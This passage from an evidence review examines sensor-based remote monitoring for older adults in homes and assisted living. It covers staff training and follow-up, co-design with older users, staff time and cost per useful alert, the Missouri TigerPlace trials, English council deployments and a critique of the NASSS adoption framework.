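Missouri researchers who introduced sensors in six assisted-living settings with 386 people found that they had to keep supporting staff after the first training session (Lane, Rantz and Skubic, 2019, *Translating Research to Practice*). They repeated the training, held staff accountable for using the alerts, and phoned to explain what particular alerts meant. The TREWS hospitals followed up their training with weekly emails. This kind of support is plausibly more useful than a longer first session, but it means paying someone to provide it for as long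 as the system runs. None of these projects measured the effect of training separately from the rest of the programme.

### Designing with older adults

Older adults can help choose what an alert says and where it appears. In *Development of a Smart Home Interface With Older Adults*, Ghorayeb, Comber and Gooberman-Hill (2023) worked with 13 people aged 65 to 89. The researchers visited them at home twice and asked them to record their daily lives for two weeks with a diary, a camera and questionnaires. Nine agreed, and six finished everything.

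Five of the 13 participants then joined design workshops. They wrote the functions they wanted on sticky notes, sorted them into topics and drew two versions of a home screen. The group chose one and called it My Buddy. It included social activities as well as health information, and they later asked for bus timetables and pollen levels.

The bus timetables may help people notice alerts. Someone who looks at a screen every morning for bus times is more likely to see a message about her sleep than someone who has to open a separate health app. But the researchers did not test whether My Buddy changed how people responded to alerts or improved their health, and the five people who joined the workshops may have been unusually interested in technology.

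Involving older people in design does not guarantee that they will answer alerts. Residents, housing managers and community health workers helped Fritz and colleagues choose the notifications, sensor positions and privacy protections, but participants answered only 9% of alerts. The collaboration also shaped other parts of the service, including the use of health workers who spoke participants' languages. People in Schoenborn's interviews recommended that developers start from users' problems and involve users more, but these were opinions about what would help.

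### Staff who check alerts and phone people

A phone call can reach people who don't open messages, and the caller can ask about things the sensors can't measure. After a "Homebody" alert in the US smart-home study, the caller asked how the participant felt and when they had last gone out or had a visitor. If it seemed useful, the participant also took their blood pressure or other readings with study equipment.

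Other services use call centres. *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values* describes one for older tenants in six subsidised US buildings, who paid $5 to $15 a month. The system sends an alert if, for instance, nobody passes the bedroom door in the morning or someone stays in the bathroom too long. The call centre rings the tenant, then the family, and in some cases the emergency services if nobody answers. In the UK, *TIHM* describes a monitoring team that contacts people about alerts from the homes of people with dementia and records what happened. An NHS trust in Surrey now offers this service. The team's records can help developers check which alerts were right.

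Staff time per useful alert depends heavily on the definition of "useful". The table assumes that staff spend two minutes looking at each alert and ten minutes on each follow-up contact, including notes.

| | US smart homes | Swiss home nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that staff handled | 3,698 | 608 |
| Follow-up contacts | 1,060 | 94 |
| Useful results | 72 interventions | 137 directly useful alerts |
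| Staff time per useful result | 4.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The Swiss figure is almost certainly too low. It counts only the alerts that nurses said needed a call or visit, leaving out some irrelevant ones that they also followed up, and a home visit takes far longer than ten minutes. The Swiss nurses could also call an alert useful if it only gave them information, whereas the US count required advice or some other help. On the same assumptions, US staff spent about 27 to 30 hours for each time a nurse recommended same-day or urgent care.

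The US figure may understate the value of the calls, because participants said contact with nurses and health workers was the best part of the service. It could also overstate the value of the sensors. A friendly weekly call alone might have provided much of the same benefit, and the study had no comparison group that could rule this out.

Checking alerts in the US took about 300 hours over six months for 48 homes, so one full-time worker could cover around 150 homes. At an assumed $30 an hour, this would cost about $375 per home per year, slightly less than the one-time hardware cost of up to $400. Fritz and colleagues also paid for engineers, training and internet connections, and gave health workers an extra $3 an hour for each additional language they spoke.

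Covering nights and weekends would cost much more. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about four and a half full-time jobs, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A service with 150 homes could hardly justify this, but a call centre with several thousand could. However, staff at a large centre are less likely to know the person they are ringing or to speak her language.

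The health system and insurance leaders Schoenborn interviewed also worried about staff wages. One said that even if an insurer reimbursed the technology, hiring someone to work with it would require "a really massive return on investment".

Better tools can also help staff respond faster. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Digital Health Platform and Wearable Devices Improve Outcomes*, a pilot study in assisted living, the average time to reach a resident after an alert fell from almost 13 minutes to just over eight. The study compared times at its start and end, so staff may have become faster for other reasons, such as practice or knowing they were being timed. Residents' average length of stay was 40% longer than in communities without the system.

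*A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities* reports a smaller difference. After a year, 63% of residents were still living at the facility with sensors, compared with 49% at the one without. The facilities had only 38 and 45 residents respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The residents with sensors also needed slightly less care at the start, and any other difference between the two buildings, such as a better manager, could have affected the result.

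### The Missouri evaluations

The University of Missouri has the longest record of combining sensors with nurses. At TigerPlace, a retirement community, registered nurses coordinate every resident's care, and some residents also have sensors that send the nurses alerts. *Enhanced registered nurse care coordination with sensor technology* (Rantz, Lane and colleagues, 2015) compared residents with and without sensors over 4.8 years.

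| | With sensors | Without sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 52 | 81 |
| Nurse care coordination | Yes | Yes |
| Average length of stay | 1,557 days (4.3 years) | 936 days (2.6 years) |

The difference of 1.7 years is large and unlikely to be chance. Both groups had nurse coordination, so the difference is evidence about what sensors add to good nursing, but not about how sensors would work without it. The groups were similar in age, number of chronic illnesses, mood, mental function and ability to manage daily tasks.

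But the researchers did not assign the sensors at random, and the length of the stays suggests that the comparison may be biased in favour of the sensors. The sensor group stayed an average of 4.3 years in a study that covered 4.8 years, so either most of the group lived at TigerPlace for nearly the whole period or their stays began before it. If residents tended to get sensors after they had already lived there for a while, people who died or moved out early would have ended up in the other group. The sensor group would then have had longer stays even if the alerts did nothing.

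Trade press coverage made the effect sound larger. Provider Magazine's *Technology Comes Of Age In The LTC World* reports that sensors and nurse coordination together add 2.5 years to residents' stays. That matches the gap between the average stay of 4.3 years at TigerPlace and the national median of 1.8 years for senior housing, but a few very long stays can pull an average well above the median. People who choose TigerPlace may also differ from people in other senior housing.

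Rantz told the magazine that the cost was $300 to $350 a month "with nurse care coordination", though it is unclear whether this includes the nurses' pay. Rantz and colleagues estimate that living at TigerPlace with sensors could save about $30,000 per person compared with a nursing home, or $87,000 if Medicaid would have paid for the person's nursing home care. These projections depend on the sensors having kept people out of nursing homes.

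The assisted-living trial with the morning emails is better evidence because it randomly assigned 171 residents of 13 communities to either sensors that alerted the nursing staff or usual care, for about a year. Residents without sensors declined faster on several measures of walking. Their walking speed fell by 0.073 metres per second, more than the 0.05 that researchers consider the smallest meaningful change. Healthcare costs did not differ between the groups.

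This trial is the best evidence that alerts can improve older people's health when staff are nearby to act on them. The benefit was in walking, however, and the trial does not support the claim that sensors save money. The result may not apply to people in ordinary homes, where no nurse makes regular rounds. In the Canadian trial by Donelle and colleagues, where only a relative or friend received the alerts, sensors did not clearly delay moves to long-term care.

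Missouri researchers have since extended the approach to older and disabled people living in the community. Robinson and Washington (2023) note in *Sensor-Enhanced Care Coordination to Address Older Adult Health* that these people often move house, which makes them harder to enrol. Each move would also mean reinstalling the sensors and establishing a new baseline.

Some of the researchers have a stake in the results. In *Improving Diagnosis for Older Adults through In-Home Sensing*, Skubic discloses that she owns a small share of Foresite Healthcare, the company that licensed the sensor work from her university. The university manages the conflict of interest, but a trial by an independent team would be more convincing.

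### Home sensors in English social care

Wherton and colleagues studied what happened when three councils used sensors as part of ordinary care. They interviewed 51 staff and other professionals, as well as families and service users, and gave the councils pseudonyms.

| Council | Scale | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Riverbourne | About 100 users at a time | A monitoring team contacts the family, who check on the person or send someone |
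| Eastvale | More than 600 in use | The supplier handles urgent alerts, and families watch for slower changes |
| Steelgate | Pilot for up to 60 people | A home care provider and the council, or the family and the supplier after a hospital stay |

In all three areas, the service relied heavily on relatives, even where professionals monitored the data. A Riverbourne family took the sleep graphs to a hospital specialist, who investigated possible sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Without a relative willing to do this, the graphs might not have been followed up.

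The councils had to change much more than the equipment in people's homes. Riverbourne first used sensors for six weeks after people left hospital. Hospitals were slow to send information, and by the time installers had fitted the sensors, too little of the six weeks remained to establish a baseline. After six months, the council shifted towards assessments and long-term monitoring. Eastvale dealt with the same problem by placing specialist staff in hospitals, and its supplier reserved an installer who could fit sensors within 72 hours.

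Other obstacles were practical. In Steelgate, more than 60% of users needed an internet connection, which the council had not planned for. The sensors there could not send urgent alerts because they were incompatible with the existing emergency system. Riverbourne's monitoring software did not connect to social care records, so staff emailed charts as PDFs and social workers saved them by hand.

Staff enthusiasm also affected who got sensors. A Riverbourne team member said that this depended more on which practitioners made referrals than on who could benefit. Home care workers often did not know what the sensors were for, and some feared that the sensors were monitoring them. Councils did sometimes compare the sensor data with care workers' visit records.

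Many people told the researchers that sensors saved money, but the evaluation could not test this. None of the councils routinely recorded quality of life, and health services and suppliers held much of the other data. A survey in Steelgate received 18 replies at the start and 12 about three months later.

When care began, care packages in Eastvale cost an average of £1,005 a week for people with sensors and £725 for similar people without them. Because these are starting costs, they do not show that sensors made care more expensive. It is more likely that practitioners offered sensors to people with complicated needs that the records did not capture. This difference in needs would also distort a simple comparison of hospital admissions or moves into care homes.

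Council staff introduced the researchers to the interviewees, who may have been more engaged than most. The researchers could not interview service users who lacked the mental capacity to consent, although many people with sensors had dementia. These limits make the evaluation weak evidence about whether the services improve people's lives, though it is still good evidence about how much work they take.

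### Applying the NASSS framework

Wherton and colleagues organised their findings with the NASSS (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) framework. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues developed it in *Beyond Adoption* (2017) from six case studies of health and care technology in the UK and a review of 28 earlier frameworks. They wanted to explain why people refuse or abandon promising technologies, and why small projects so often fail to grow.

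The framework has questions in seven domains and rates the challenges in each as simple, complicated or complex. Simple challenges are predictable and have few parts. Complicated ones have many interacting parts, and complex ones are also unpredictable and hard to break down. The table applies the framework to Riverbourne's monitoring team. The facts come from the evaluation, but the ratings are judgements that another reader might dispute.

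| Domain | Riverbourne's service | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Nearly half of users have memory problems, and their needs change | Complex |
| Technology | Two sensor platforms, which cannot tell people in a shared home apart | Complicated |
| Value | Staff and families see benefits, but nobody has measured savings | Complicated |
| Users | Relatives have to respond, and practitioners vary in confidence | Complex |
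| Organisations | It is unclear who must act on slow changes | Complex |
| Wider system | The health service may benefit but does not share the funding | Complex |
| Change over time | The service moved from hospital discharge to long-term monitoring | Complicated |

The table helps explain why a more accurate sensor would not be enough. Such a sensor might reduce false alerts, but relatives would still have to respond, and the council would still have to decide who acts on a gradual change. One team member said short-term monitoring needs someone to look at the data regularly and that this "isn't really in place".

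Greenhalgh and colleagues hoped the framework would help predict which programmes would succeed, subject to further testing. In their case studies, programmes that were complex in several domains rarely or never became part of routine care. One provided GPS trackers to seven people with cognitive impairment who wandered. It needed a lot of adjustment for each person, and only three of the seven were still using a tracker at the end.

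But the researchers partly built the framework from these same cases, so the cases can't show how well it predicts new ones. It also has no rule for turning seven ratings into a probability of success, and someone who already knows that a project failed may rate it as more complex. Riverbourne is complex in four domains, yet its service spread from a pilot to the whole county and had more than 700 uses between 2021 and 2024. It had only about 100 users at a time, so people could disagree about whether it succeeded or failed to scale up. The framework is more useful as a list of questions to settle before installation, such as who will phone the resident if her daughter does not answer.
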